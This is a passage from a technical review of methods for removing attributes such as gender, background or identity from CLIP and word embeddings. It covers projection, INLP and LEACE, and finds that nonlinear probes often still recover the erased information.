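Strengthening the helpful concepts has a weaker effect. Adila and colleagues report that it raises the margins on CelebA for both kinds of image, but for CLIP it slightly lowers worst-group accuracy, with or without removal. Widening the margin on an image that the classifier already gets right does not improve accuracy.

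Removal makes ALIGN perform worse on Waterbirds. Adila and colleagues found that the harmful (background) and helpful (bird) vectors were indistinguishable in ALIGN's text space, so subtracting the background vector also removed information about the bird. Even correctly named concepts can't be separated this way if the text encoder gives them the same direction.

More thorough removal isn't always better either. RoboShot normally makes the harmful vectors orthogonal to each other before subtracting them, so that everything in their span is removed. Without this step, subtracting one vector can put back part of another. On Waterbirds with ViT-B/32, skipping it raised worst-group accuracy after removal from 50.4% to 58.3%, but lowered average accuracy from 82.0% to 79.5%. Adila and colleagues infer from such results that the vectors were already nearly orthogonal, but then the two versions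 should have performed almost identically.

### The direction for "land"

Photographs of land often include sky or cattle, and Adila and colleagues suspected that the vector for the word "land" also encodes them. To isolate the concept of land, they asked a language model for a long list of related concepts and averaged their embeddings. They hoped that what the embeddings had in common would remain and the rest would cancel out.

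The first test of the idea covered four colours and the concept "square", with 100 web-search images for each. The averaged vector was closer to the images in all five cases, but only slightly. For "blue" the cosine similarity rose from 0.213 to 0.229, and for "green" from 0.237 to 0.241.

The effect on Waterbirds was much larger:

| | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 29.6% | 86.6% |
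| Single words "land" and "water" removed | 31.5% | 87.1% |
| Averaged vectors removed | 55.1% | 78.8% |

The single words had almost no effect. The averaged vectors raised worst-group accuracy by 25.5 points but lowered average accuracy by 7.8 points. Averaging could give a purer direction for land, as Adila and colleagues believe. But an average over many related concepts may also cover more of what a land background looks like, including the sky and the cattle, and so remove more. The fall in average accuracy fits both explanations, since even a perfect edit lowers the margin when the background matches the bird.

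The words used to name the concepts strongly affect the result. With ViT-B/32 and the same class prompts, RoboShot's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 54.4% with concepts from ChatGPT, 39.9% with those from GPT-2, and 32.4% with those from Flan-T5, a smaller language model.

### The modality gap

A similarity of 0.24 between the word "green" and pictures of green things seems low compared with the 0.65 to 0.85 that Chuang and colleagues measured between prompts that describe quite different things. The difference arises because CLIP's image vectors occupy one region of the joint embedding and its text vectors another, a separation known as the modality gap. CLIP's training loss allows this gap because it only compares similarities. If an image has a similarity of 0.24 with its own caption and 0.15 with every other caption, it is matched correctly.

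If the gap only shifts all text vectors by the same amount, it doesn't affect a direction defined by subtracting one text vector from another, because the shift cancels. It does affect the vector for a single prompt. Suppose the prompts for water and land have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and their difference points exactly along the image direction for the background. Each prompt vector then has a shared part of length 0.95 and a background part of length 0.32. Projecting one of these prompts out of the image vectors leaves 95% of the background component, while projecting out their difference removes all of it.

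A more serious problem arises if the image encoder represents an attribute partly along directions that text vectors hardly use. The training loss depends on an image vector only through its similarities to texts, so it does little to keep the encoder from using such directions. Suppose text vectors use only the first two of three coordinates, the text-defined direction for water is (1, 0, 0), and the average water image minus the average land image is (0.6, 0, 0.8). After projection, (0, 0, 0.8) remains. The background no longer affects the zero-shot classifier, because the class prompts have no component along the third coordinate. But a probe can still use the remaining difference between water and land images, which is 80% as long as the original.

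Waterbirds has background labels, so one could easily measure the angle directly by subtracting the average embedding of land images from that of water images and comparing the result with the text difference. Adila and colleagues do not report this angle, and the other evidence is indirect. Gerych and colleagues found that directions from labelled images debias better than those from prompts, which suggests that the two kinds of direction differ.

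*Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* tests associations separately in text vectors and image vectors. One test measures whether "male" goes with science and "female" with the liberal arts more than the reverse. The text vectors showed a large, significant effect in the reverse direction, while the image vectors showed a small positive effect that was not significant. In the test of careers and family, the image vectors significantly linked men with careers. The two science results should agree in sign if images and texts arrange gender and science in the same way. Their disagreement doesn't tell us the angle between the text and image gender directions, though, because the words and pictures used in the tests may not represent "science" equally well.

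### Learning the directions from images

Text can also help to choose among directions found from image embeddings. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) first find the 50 directions that best account for a set of image vectors. They then rotate these axes so that each image has large values on a few and small values on the rest, which tends to make each axis correspond to something recognisable. They interpret each axis by the sentences that score highest on it. If an axis's top sentences for the Waterbirds dataset mention different birds but the same background, they treat the axis as spurious and set its coefficient to zero in every image.

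With CLIP ViT-B/32, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 38.1% to 60.7% and average accuracy from 84.8% to 89.6%. Rebuilding the embeddings from all 50 axes gave 39.0% and 85.5%, so most of the gain came from removing the background axes rather than from the compression.

With the same architecture and class prompts, RoboShot's removal step raised worst-group accuracy by 22.5 points, compared with 22.6 here. The comparison is rough because the unedited models started ten points apart, but the learned directions don't appear to correct the worst group any better. They do less damage elsewhere, since average accuracy rose by 4.8 points instead of 1.3. Accuracy doesn't measure whether they also remove more of the background from the image vectors.

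On CelebA, Zhao and colleagues treat eyeglasses, not gender, as the spurious attribute. Removing eyeglasses raised worst-group accuracy from 74.2% to 75.1%, but rebuilding the images without removing anything had already raised it to 74.9%, so the removal itself added only 0.2 points. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy widened from 7.0 to 7.5 points.

### Matching images with text after the edit

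Editing the image vectors can also weaken their match with captions. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* attributes this to unequal debiasing, which can occur even when a method edits both image and text vectors, because it may not remove the corresponding information from each. The paper proposes a small trained network that estimates a bias component for each image and text, makes the image and text estimates similar, and then subtracts them from the vectors.

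This explanation can't fully account for the damage done by plain projection. Without rescaling, plain projection gives the same scores whether it edits one side or both, because either way it subtracts the product (v · x)(v · z) from the score. When a photograph of a woman is paired with the caption "a woman", that product is part of a correct match, and editing both sides doesn't restore it. Unequal treatment matters more when a method removes different directions from the two sides or uses a trained network.

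In *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees Across Modalities*, Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead blame the removal of content that the prompts share. Projecting out whole prompts removes this content, so they project out only the differences between prompts. They apply these text-defined directions to images as well as texts, which assumes the directions fit both.

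They also prove a limit on the damage. Let ℓ be one minus the cosine similarity between an edited vector and its original. The similarity between an image and a text can then change by at most

√(2ℓ_image) + √(2ℓ_text)

because √(2ℓ) is the distance that the edit moves a vector of length one. The guarantee is weak at the scale of CLIP's similarities. If both edited vectors keep a similarity of 0.98 with their originals, the bound allows a change of 0.4, whereas pictures of green things had a similarity of only 0.24 with the word "green". To guarantee a change of at most 0.02 with equal edits, both vectors would need a similarity of 0.99995 with their originals.

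### Removing a smile from search results

Projection can work well when the user wants to correct one visible attribute in a search. In *SPELUNKA*, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) present a tool for finding associations that nobody thought to look for. The tool captions a set of images, extracts objects and descriptions from the captions, and checks which are more or less common among the top search results than in the whole set. To test detection, they added an artificial greyscale bias.

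A search of the FairFace photographs for "good" with AIMv2, another vision-language model, over-represented smiling faces. Projecting out the smile direction brought their share of the results back to its level in the whole dataset. Captions often mention smiling, so a text encoder has a good chance of learning a usable direction for it. Correcting the search also requires removing only the part of that direction that affects the query "good", so the image vectors could still contain information about who is smiling without changing the ranking.

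Such an edit has to start with an audit of the particular model, because the same query can skew results in opposite directions in different models. For the query "person", Parent and colleagues found that smiling faces were 12.3 percentage points more common in AIMv2's top results than in the dataset, but 8.7 points less common in the top results of a ViT-L/14 version of CLIP.

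## Attributes spread over several correlated directions

A direction defined by text, such as "water" or "smile", is only a guess at how an embedding represents an attribute. Before CLIP existed, researchers found that removing such a direction from word embeddings could leave the attribute easy to recover from the rest of the vector.

### Gender in word embeddings

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied word2vec vectors, which give each word 300 numbers based on how it occurs in Google News articles. In these vectors, "man" minus "woman" is close to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker", which gives the paper its title. They found a gender direction by subtracting the vectors within ten pairs such as "she" and "he" and taking the main direction of the differences. They then set the component along this direction to zero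 in every word that isn't gendered by definition, so "nurse" lost its gender component and "queen" kept it. A further step made each neutral word equally close to both members of gendered pairs.

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could also link neutral words to each other. "Receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", perhaps because both words have female associations. After the edit, "receptionist" and "waitress" were no longer among the five occupations most associated with softball, but "bookkeeper" still was.

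In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) measured how much of this indirect association survived. They left out words that are gendered by definition and labelled the others male or female by their component along "he" minus "she" before the edit. The edit had removed almost exactly that component, so anything that still predicted the labels had to come from other parts of the vector.

In one test they ran k-means, which groups nearby vectors without using labels, on the 500 most male and 500 most female words. In another they trained a nonlinear classifier (a support vector machine, or SVM, with an RBF kernel) on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. Guessing would score 50% in both tests.

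| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Two k-means clusters, agreement with gender | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Nonlinear classifier, accuracy on held-out words | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Professions: correlation of original bias with number of male-associated neighbours | 0.747 | 0.606 |

These tests used the most strongly gendered words, so recovery may be much weaker for ordinary words. Still, even a linear classifier could sort at least 92.5% of the 1,000 words correctly after the edit, because the boundary between two k-means clusters is flat and lies halfway between their centres.

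The clusters survive because a projection changes most similarities only slightly. If two words both have a gender component of 0.3, their similarity falls by only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. "Nurse" therefore stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", even though none of them is now closer to "she" than to "he". The earlier toy example had the same problem on a small scale, since its second coordinate still separated water from land.

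### Iterative nullspace projection

A natural response is to find the remaining directions and remove them too. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, do this with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which learns the directions from labelled examples:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the embeddings, and call its weight vector w.
2. Project w out of every embedding. The classifier now gives every embedding the same score.
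3. Train a new classifier on the projected embeddings and remove its weight vector as well.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

The nullspace of a classifier is the set of vectors that its weights score as zero. Each new weight vector is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so the rounds combine into one projection matrix that a user can apply to new embeddings.

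Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe, another set of word vectors, using labels derived from "he" minus "she". A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. An RBF-kernel SVM, the type Gonen and Goldberg used, did no better than chance on the same vectors, so one nonlinear classifier can still detect the gender association after erasure when another cannot.

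They also compared ten directions from INLP with ten directions taken from the differences within hand-picked word pairs, such as "woman" and "man" or "mother" and "father". A linear classifier reached 54.4% accuracy after the INLP directions were removed and 80.7% after the hand-picked ones were removed. The test somewhat favours INLP, which fits its directions to the same labels that the classifier predicts. Still, the hand-picked pairs closely resemble the prompts people write for CLIP, and removing their ten directions left most of the gender information accessible to a linear classifier.

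INLP can also miss conditional leakage, such as when a classifier can predict gender among nurses but not across a whole set of biographies. Ravfogel and colleagues address this by training each round's classifier on biographies from one randomly chosen profession.

### Why extra rounds remove unrelated content

For an attribute with two values, each round deletes one whole dimension from every vector, along with anything else that varies in that dimension. The signal is strong for the first classifier but weak for later ones, whose weights increasingly fit accidents of the training sample and features that merely correlate with the attribute. Each of these later rounds still removes a full dimension. *Shielded Representations (2023)* notes that the vectors shrink at every step and would eventually reach zero, and proposes replacing the linear classifiers with nonlinear ones.

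INLP may also need more rounds than necessary, because a good direction for predicting an attribute isn't necessarily a good one to remove. Suppose the average female vector minus the average male vector is (1, 1), and the variance within each group is 1 along the first coordinate and 4 along the second. The best linear classifier relies mostly on the less noisy first coordinate, with weights proportional to (1, 0.25). If the variation within each group is Gaussian and the groups are equally large, this classifier is right about 71% of the time. Projecting out the direction of its weights leaves the group averages 0.73 apart, and a second classifier is right about 57% of the time. Projecting out the second classifier's direction as well reduces every two-dimensional vector to zero.

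Projecting out (1, 1) instead would make the averages equal in one step and keep a dimension. Linear guardedness requires only equal averages, a fact also used by LEACE, a later closed-form eraser. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this shortcut on word embeddings. Projecting out the difference between group averages once gave linear protection comparable to 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the nearest neighbours of random words less. Most of INLP's effects came after the embeddings were linearly guarded. INLP did score better on a test of stereotyped associations, so the extra rounds had some effect on bias.

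The effect on other information varies widely. Ravfogel and colleagues found that INLP raised the correlation between word similarities and human judgements on SimLex-999 from 0.373 to 0.489. When they classified biographies by profession using vectors from the language model BERT, 300 rounds of INLP lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2% and roughly halved the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession.

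Removing an attribute did more damage when it correlated with the task. Ravfogel and colleagues classified tweets as happy or sad after removing information about whether the writer used African American or Standard American English. With the dialects evenly split between the sentiments, accuracy hardly changed (76% to 75%). With an 80–20 split, it fell from 84% to 67%. Some of that drop was intended, since the classifier could no longer use dialect, which alone would predict sentiment 80% of the time. But 67% is well below the 76% it achieved with the even split, when dialect didn't help predict sentiment. Either INLP deleted information about sentiment, or the network had learned less of it because it could rely on dialect.

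### A learned bias subspace in CLIP

*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025, for the computer vision conference CVPR 2026) applies INLP to vision-language models in a method called Subspace Projection Debiasing (SPD). These are not the Zhao and Li who learned interpretable axes from CLIP's image vectors.

They developed it in response to SFID, an earlier method that picks the individual coordinates most useful for predicting an attribute and overwrites them with neutral values. Zhao and colleagues applied SFID to CLIP ViT-B/32 embeddings of FairFace photographs. Overwriting 100 of the 512 coordinates lowered the accuracy of a linear gender probe only from 94.7% to 94.0%. Of the 100 coordinates chosen for gender, 37 were also chosen for race, which they take as evidence that the attributes are entangled. Two random sets of 100 would share about 20. Age and race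 shared 20, so the evidence of entanglement is weaker for that pair.

SPD trains a logistic regression to predict the attribute, projects out its weights, and repeats. If the rows of a matrix U are the removed directions, made orthogonal and of length one, the edited embedding is

x″ = x − UᵀUx + UᵀUx̄

where x̄ is a neutral mean, the average of the embeddings whose attribute a separate classifier (a random forest) is least sure about. The last term is there because ordinary embeddings don't centre on zero along the removed directions. Setting those components to zero can move every vector into a region where the model never places an image, and the neutral mean puts them back at a typical position.

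The added term is the same for every image, so a linear probe can't use it to tell images apart. It can still affect classification, because it adds a different constant to each class's score. In a test with 52 occupations, adding the mean raised ResNet-50 CLIP's accuracy from 50.2% to 51.4%, close to the unedited model's 51.9%. The gender disparity stayed about the same. With ViT-B/32, the gain was only 0.3 points, less than the reported uncertainty.

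Zhao and colleagues tested leakage only with linear probes, which were again logistic regressions. The table gives the probes' accuracy on FairFace, with the number of removed directions in the first column.

| Removed | Gender, after removing gender | Race, after removing race | Age, after removing age | Gender, after removing race | Gender, after removing age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.7% | 71.4% | 60.2% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
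| 1 | 92.9% | 71.5% | 60.2% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| 5 | 67.7% | 27.5% | 30.0% | 94.7% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 59.3% | 19.1% | 29.6% | 68.3% | 55.5% |

Random guessing would score 50% for gender, 14.3% for race and 11.1% for age. Always guessing the most common age group would score higher than 11.1%, so the age probe may be detecting less information than a comparison with 11.1% suggests.

Removing five directions eliminates much of the target attribute and leaves gender almost untouched when the target is race or age. Removing ten clearly damages other attributes as well, and removing age then hides gender more thoroughly than removing gender does. Zhao and colleagues state in their conference slides that lowering the accuracy for one attribute does not affect the other two, which is roughly true at five directions but not at ten. The comparison across attributes is also uncertain, because one round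 of INLP on nine age groups can produce up to nine directions, and the paper doesn't make clear whether "five" and "ten" refer to rounds or single directions.

The fall from 94.7% to 92.9% after removing the first direction may be small just because the first probe's weights were a poor choice of direction, so it doesn't prove that gender needs a whole subspace. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare those weights with the difference between the two groups' averages. Race and age can require several directions, since the averages of seven racial groups can differ along six directions and those of nine age groups along eight.

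### What the Flickr30K sweep can establish

In the supplement to *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao and colleagues vary the number of gender directions removed in an image search task. They took 1,000 photographs from Flickr30K, a dataset of captioned pictures, made the captions gender-neutral, and used them as queries with CLIP ResNet-50. Recall at 1 is the percentage of captions for which the right photograph comes first. Skew@100 resembles MaxSkew, but it compares each gender's share of the top 100 results with its share of the dataset, and it counts under-representation as well as over-representation.

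| Directions removed | Recall at 1 | Skew@100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 57.24 ± 0.58 | 0.188 ± 0.094 |
| 1 | 57.11 ± 0.55 | 0.161 ± 0.103 |
| 3 | 57.04 ± 0.73 | 0.153 ± 0.100 |
| 5 | 56.97 ± 0.57 | 0.118 ± 0.083 |
| 7 | 55.47 ± 0.57 | 0.117 ± 0.097 |
| 10 | 55.32 ± 0.65 | 0.117 ± 0.085 |

Each average comes from ten runs, and the figure after the ± sign is the standard deviation. If the runs were independent, the standard error of each average is its standard deviation divided by √10, or about 0.03 for skew and 0.2 for recall.

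When ten directions are removed instead of one, skew falls by 0.045, with a standard error of about 0.042, so the drop could easily be chance. Recall falls by 1.79 points, with a standard error of about 0.27, which is very unlikely to be chance. The sweep is therefore good evidence that removing ten directions harms retrieval more than removing one, but not that it makes the results fairer. Skew with ten directions removed is 1.8 standard errors lower than in the unedited model, which is suggestive at best.

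Zhao and colleagues chose five directions as the best balance. Recall drops by 1.5 points between five and seven directions, about six standard errors, which supports stopping at five. The skew figures don't show whether five directions are better than three. If every setting used the same ten samples of photographs, comparing the settings sample by sample might give a clearer answer, but the supplement reports only averages and deviations.

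The evidence for lower skew is stronger with ViT-B/32, where removing five directions reduced skew from 0.172 to 0.070, a drop of nearly three standard errors, without lowering recall. But SFID reduced it to 0.074, even though it had left gender almost fully recoverable from the same model's FairFace embeddings. An edit can evidently make search results more balanced without removing much gender information from the image vectors.

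### A new direction for each query

The gender direction may also depend on the subject. The change from "a male nurse" to "a female nurse" need not be parallel to the change from "a baby boy" to "a baby girl". *BendVLM* (Gerych, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore computes a direction for each query. A small language model writes male and female versions of the query, and BendVLM subtracts the original query's vector from the vector of each version. It then projects out these differences, together with the vectors of generic prompts for a man and a woman.

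The resulting text vector is at right angles to the text-defined gender directions, but it can still lie closer to pictures of one gender. A second step corrects this using reference images with gender labels. BendVLM selects the 100 images of each gender that best match the query and averages them to get μ₁ and μ₂. It then finds the vector nearest to the projected query z′ that is equally similar to both averages. Writing d for μ₁ − μ₂, the formula in the paper simplifies to

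z* = z′ − (d · z′ / ‖d‖²) d

followed by rescaling to length one. This is a projection along a label-fitted direction, computed only from images relevant to the query.

Gerych and colleagues tested the two steps separately on CelebA, using queries about hair colour. They measured imbalance as the KL divergence between the gender proportions of the 500 retrieved images and those of the whole dataset, which is zero when the two match. They also measured how well each query ranked images with the right hair colour above the others, using the AUROC for the gender on which it did worse.

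| | Imbalance, ViT-B/16 | Worst-group AUROC, ViT-B/16 | Imbalance, ViT-L/14 | Worst-group AUROC, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.140 | 0.701 | 0.118 | 0.761 |
| Same text projection for all queries | 0.071 | 0.775 | 0.146 | 0.807 |
| Text projection for each query | 0.094 | 0.772 | 0.102 | 0.796 |
| Image step only | 0.036 | 0.700 | 0.021 | 0.754 |
| Both steps | 0.016 | 0.772 | 0.011 | 0.802 |

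Tailoring the text direction to the query gave more balanced results than a fixed projection when the model was ViT-L/14, but less balanced results when it was ViT-B/16. The labelled images produced most of the improvement in balance, while the text projection improved the ranking of hair colours. Using reference images from FairFace instead of CelebA raised the imbalance for ViT-B/16 from 0.016 to 0.046, which was still lower than with text projection alone.

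Removing gender on FairFace also raised both measures of racial imbalance for every method that included a text projection, but not for the image step alone. BendVLM changes only the query, so it leaves the gender information in the stored image vectors unchanged.

### Removing a person's identity

Gender has two values in these datasets, but identity has a different value for each person. George, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, wanted companies to be able to search for copied or manipulated images without being able to recognise faces. They averaged the embeddings of 20 photographs for each of 320 people, subtracted the overall average, and found the directions along which the people differed most. They then projected 192 of these directions out of CLIP's 512-dimensional embeddings.

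This had little effect on ordinary object recognition. Nearest-neighbour classification on ImageNet, a dataset of everyday objects and animals, kept 98.3% of its original accuracy. Evidently, removing many directions can leave performance on a task nearly intact if the task depends little on them. But ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure whether the edit damages information about hair, age or expression, which is more likely to overlap with identity.

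George and colleagues also report that the identity subspaces from two face datasets are almost perfectly aligned, because their closest directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9998 for CLIP. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the closest directions of two random 192-dimensional subspaces in a 512-dimensional space would have a similarity of about 0.97.

To measure leakage, they trained verifiers to decide whether two photographs show the same person, and tested them on people who weren't in the training data. They set the threshold to accept about one in 10,000 pairs of different people. The table shows the percentage of same-person pairs that the verifiers accepted for CLIP on CelebA, by the number of photographs of each person available for training.

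| | 1 photograph | 4 photographs | 16 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear verifier, before removal | 16.4% | 19.7% | 19.8% |
| Linear verifier, after removal | 11.9% | 15.4% | 13.0% |
| Nonlinear verifier, before removal | 18.3% | 22.9% | 26.9% |
| Nonlinear verifier, after removal | 1.6% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

A verifier with no information would accept same-person pairs about 0.01% of the time, the same rate as for other pairs, so some identity information remained accessible even to the nonlinear verifier. The linear verifier recovered far more, which is odd because a neural network with two hidden layers should be able to learn something close to any linear rule. The low nonlinear figures may therefore reflect how that network was trained, or where its threshold fell, more than what the embeddings still contain.

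The linear figures are also uncertain. In a separate test of how many directions to remove, George and colleagues report 3.5% for CLIP after removing 192 directions, using the same dataset and 16 photographs per person. The table above has 13.0%. The test set contains only about 6,400 pairs of different people, so a single false match exceeds the target rate of one in 10,000.

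## What nonlinear probes recover after complete linear erasure

INLP needs many rounds to bring linear classifiers down to chance, and it damages the vectors in the process. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces the rounds with a single formula. After erasure, provably no linear predictor can recover the concept from the data used to fit the formula, so if a nonlinear probe still finds it there, a badly chosen direction can't be the reason.

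### Why equal averages are enough

Linear guardedness means that no linear score s = w · x + b has a lower expected loss than the best constant score, under any convex loss. A loss is convex if the loss at an average of scores is never higher than the average of their losses. Logistic loss and squared error are convex, but a count of mistakes is not.

Belrose and colleagues prove that linear guardedness holds exactly when every group has the same average embedding. With two groups, one half of the proof takes three steps:

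1. The average of a linear score over a group equals the score of the group's average embedding. If the two averages are equal, both groups therefore have the same average score, c.
2. Because the loss is convex, each group's average loss is at least as high as it would be if every member scored c.
3. Always answering c is therefore at least as good as the linear score, and the best constant is at least as good as c.

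For the other half, suppose the averages differ by δ = μ₁ − μ₀. Let Z be 1 for images with the attribute and 0 for the rest, and let p be the share of images with Z = 1. Under logistic loss, the best constant score gives every image a probability of p. Now add a small multiple ε of δ · (x − μ) to that score, where μ is the overall average. As ε moves up from zero, the expected loss changes at the rate

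E[(p − Z) δ · (x − μ)] = −p(1 − p)‖δ‖²

This is negative, so a small step lowers the loss and the embedding was not guarded.

The theorem gives a quick test of any edit, including a text-defined one. If the labelled groups have different average embeddings after the edit, some linear predictor can use the difference.

### The smallest edit that works

An affine edit multiplies the embedding by a matrix and adds a fixed shift, r(x) = Px + b. It turns the difference δ into Pδ, so it achieves guardedness exactly when Pδ = 0. Many matrices satisfy this, including the zero matrix. Of the affine edits that do, LEACE moves the embeddings least, measured by average squared distance.

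To derive it, consider one coordinate at a time. In coordinate i, the edit subtracts a · (x − μ) for some weights a. (Subtracting a further constant would only make the change larger.) The weights have to cancel the difference between the groups, so a · δ = δᵢ. The average squared change is aᵀΣa, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. Minimising this under the constraint gives weights proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, whichever coordinate we chose. Only the scale δᵢ varies, and so the whole edit is

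r(x) = x − (v · (x − μ)) δ, with v = Σ⁻¹δ / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

An ordinary projection measures and subtracts along the same direction. LEACE measures along v and then moves the embedding along δ. Like a good linear classifier, v gives noisy coordinates less weight. If Σ has no inverse, LEACE uses a pseudoinverse instead.

In the earlier two-dimensional example for INLP, the group averages differed by (1, 1) and the within-group variances were 1 and 4, which gives v = (0.8, 0.2). If the groups are the same size, LEACE moves the vectors by an average squared distance of 2.1, compared with 3.0 for projecting out (1, 1). Both methods make the averages equal and keep one dimension, whereas two rounds of INLP deleted both.

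LEACE removes fewer dimensions than INLP, and the difference is larger for attributes with many values. Belrose and colleagues removed information about 18 parts of speech from the vectors of the language model BERT. LEACE reduced the dimension of the vectors by 17, while twenty rounds of INLP reduced it by 360. After INLP, a classifier could still predict the part of speech more accurately than always guessing the most common one.

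### The contrast with a prompt direction

Removing a single text-defined direction gives linear guardedness only if that direction is parallel to δ. If several prompts are used, δ must lie in the space they span. In the example above, removing a gender prompt's direction that pointed along the first coordinate would leave the group averages one unit apart along the second. If the groups were normally distributed, a linear probe could still reach an AUROC of 0.64. *OASIS Uncovers* (2025), which measures stereotypes in image generators, notes that a direction computed from generated images can be more precise than one from text embeddings.

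LEACE also needs more than a direction, because its formula uses the mean and covariance of the image embeddings and labels for the attribute. A pair of sentences can't supply any of these. Once someone has fitted LEACE, a user can apply it to the prompts instead of the images. Replacing each class prompt z with z − (δ · z)v and adding the constant (δ · z)(v · μ) to its score gives the same dot products as editing every image.

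CLIP users normally rescale vectors to length one. Doing this after the erasure can undo the guarantee, because dividing each image's vector by its own length can make the group averages differ again.

### Three readings of the same embeddings

He and colleagues tested what LEACE leaves behind on CelebA. They used 85 pairs of attributes, with one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the one to erase. LEACE doesn't use the task attribute, so only the erased attributes, such as blond hair, eyeglasses and smiling, matter here. These come from a pool of 34, so several appear more than once.

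The embeddings came from four frozen encoders. CLIP ViT-B/32 and SigLIP were trained to match images with text, while DINOv2 and MAE were trained on images alone. All four produce a 768-dimensional vector per image, which He and colleagues did not rescale to length one.

They split the data by person, so that a probe could not succeed by recognising a face it had seen in training. They set aside 20% of the people for exploratory work and reserved the other 8,142, with 161,840 images, for the main experiment, which used five-fold cross-validation. In each fold, they divided the people outside the test set into a large group for fitting the eraser and a separate, smaller one for training the attackers.

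One attacker was a logistic regression. The other was a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 and 64 units, with predictions averaged over three training runs. The table gives the range across the four encoders, after averaging over the 85 pairs.

| Probe | Images used to test it | AUROC after LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | the images used to fit the eraser | exactly 0.5 |
| Logistic regression | new people | 0.538 to 0.554 |
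| Small neural network | new people | 0.863 to 0.903 |

The value of exactly 0.5 follows from the theorem. On the fitting images, the group averages are equal, so the best logistic regression gives every image the same score. Every comparison is then a tie, which counts as half. Testing a probe on these images confirms that the formula was implemented correctly, but does not measure leakage on other images.

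### Why the linear guarantee slips on new images

The slight success of the linear probe on new people comes from estimating δ on a finite sample. He and colleagues analyse this in coordinates rescaled so that the variance within each group is about one in every direction. If the eraser is fitted on n images, each coordinate of the estimated difference has an error variance of about 1/(np(1 − p)). Removing the estimated direction eliminates most of the true difference, but leaves a piece about as long as the estimation error. In D dimensions, its squared length is roughly

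(D − 1) / (np(1 − p))

This expression doesn't include the strength of the original signal, so an attribute that was very easy to detect leaves no more behind than a fainter one, as long as the signal is large compared with the estimation error. The amount left behind increases with the number of dimensions and decreases with the number of images used for fitting.

For normally distributed groups, a linear score that pointed exactly along the leftover piece would reach an AUROC of

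Φ(√((D − 1) / (2np(1 − p))))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The proportions of the split imply that each eraser was fitted on about 93,000 images. With 768 dimensions, the formula then gives 0.55 for an attribute that half the images have and 0.62 for one that 5% have. A real attacker has to estimate the leftover direction and will do worse than this, so sampling error alone can account for the observed 0.538 to 0.554.

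Smaller datasets are more susceptible to this effect. With 4,795 images, the size of the Waterbirds training set, the same formula gives 0.71 even for a balanced attribute. If a linear probe beats chance on the test set after LEACE is fitted on Waterbirds, this effect may be the only reason.

### What the neural network uses

Sampling error can't explain 0.863 to 0.903. LEACE applies the same affine map to every image embedding to make the group averages equal. Groups with equal averages can still differ in spread, in how their coordinates vary together, or in more complicated ways.

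Two groups can remain distinguishable even when their means and spreads are equal. For example, one group could lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the other at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both average zero, and each coordinate takes the values 1 and −1 equally often in both groups. But the product of the coordinates is always 1 in the first group and −1 in the second, which a small neural network can easily learn. *MANCE* describes such covariance differences as a signal that LEACE leaves for nonlinear probes.

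When He and colleagues compared only images with the same task label, the attacking networks kept between 91.5% and 97.3% of their original advantage over chance after LEACE removed the linear signal. That signal must have largely duplicated information the networks could get from the rest of the embedding.

*MANCE* reports a leak that looks much smaller on the same CLIP architecture and dataset, mostly because it is measured differently. After LEACE, a neural network's accuracy was only about 4 to 7 points above always guessing the more common answer. If 10% of people wear glasses, always answering "no" is right 90% of the time, so even a network that ranks the images well may gain only a few points of accuracy. The experiment also used only 1,200 training images per attribute, which limits what the network can learn. The small training set also limits the eraser, so some of the 4 to 7 points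 may be linear leakage.

Experiments on text show the same gap. In *Shielded Representations*, another linear eraser, RLACE, lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting the gender association of GloVe words from 100% to 53.8%, but a nonlinear classifier still reached 92.5%. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) tested LEACE on 300-dimensional text embeddings and an attribute with two equally likely values. LEACE reduced accuracy at recovering the attribute only from 88.0% to 84.5%, and accuracy on the intended task barely changed (75.8% and 75.7%).

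The same paper casts doubt on Ravfogel and colleagues' finding that an RBF-kernel SVM performs at chance after INLP. It reports 94.4% with the same training and test data and the same type of classifier. The classifier's settings or the number of INLP rounds may explain the difference. When one probe fails, then, even another probe of the same type may succeed.

A simple probe can recover more than a neural network. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026), a neural network recovered one attribute with 52.9% accuracy after nonlinear erasure, against a baseline of 50.1%. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of similar examples, reached 57.3%.

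### Labels, prompts and the joint space

He and colleagues' experiment differs in two ways from removing a text-defined direction in CLIP. They derived their erasers from labels, and they took their CLIP vectors from just before the final matrix, which turns 768 numbers into the 512-number joint embedding that CLIP compares with text.

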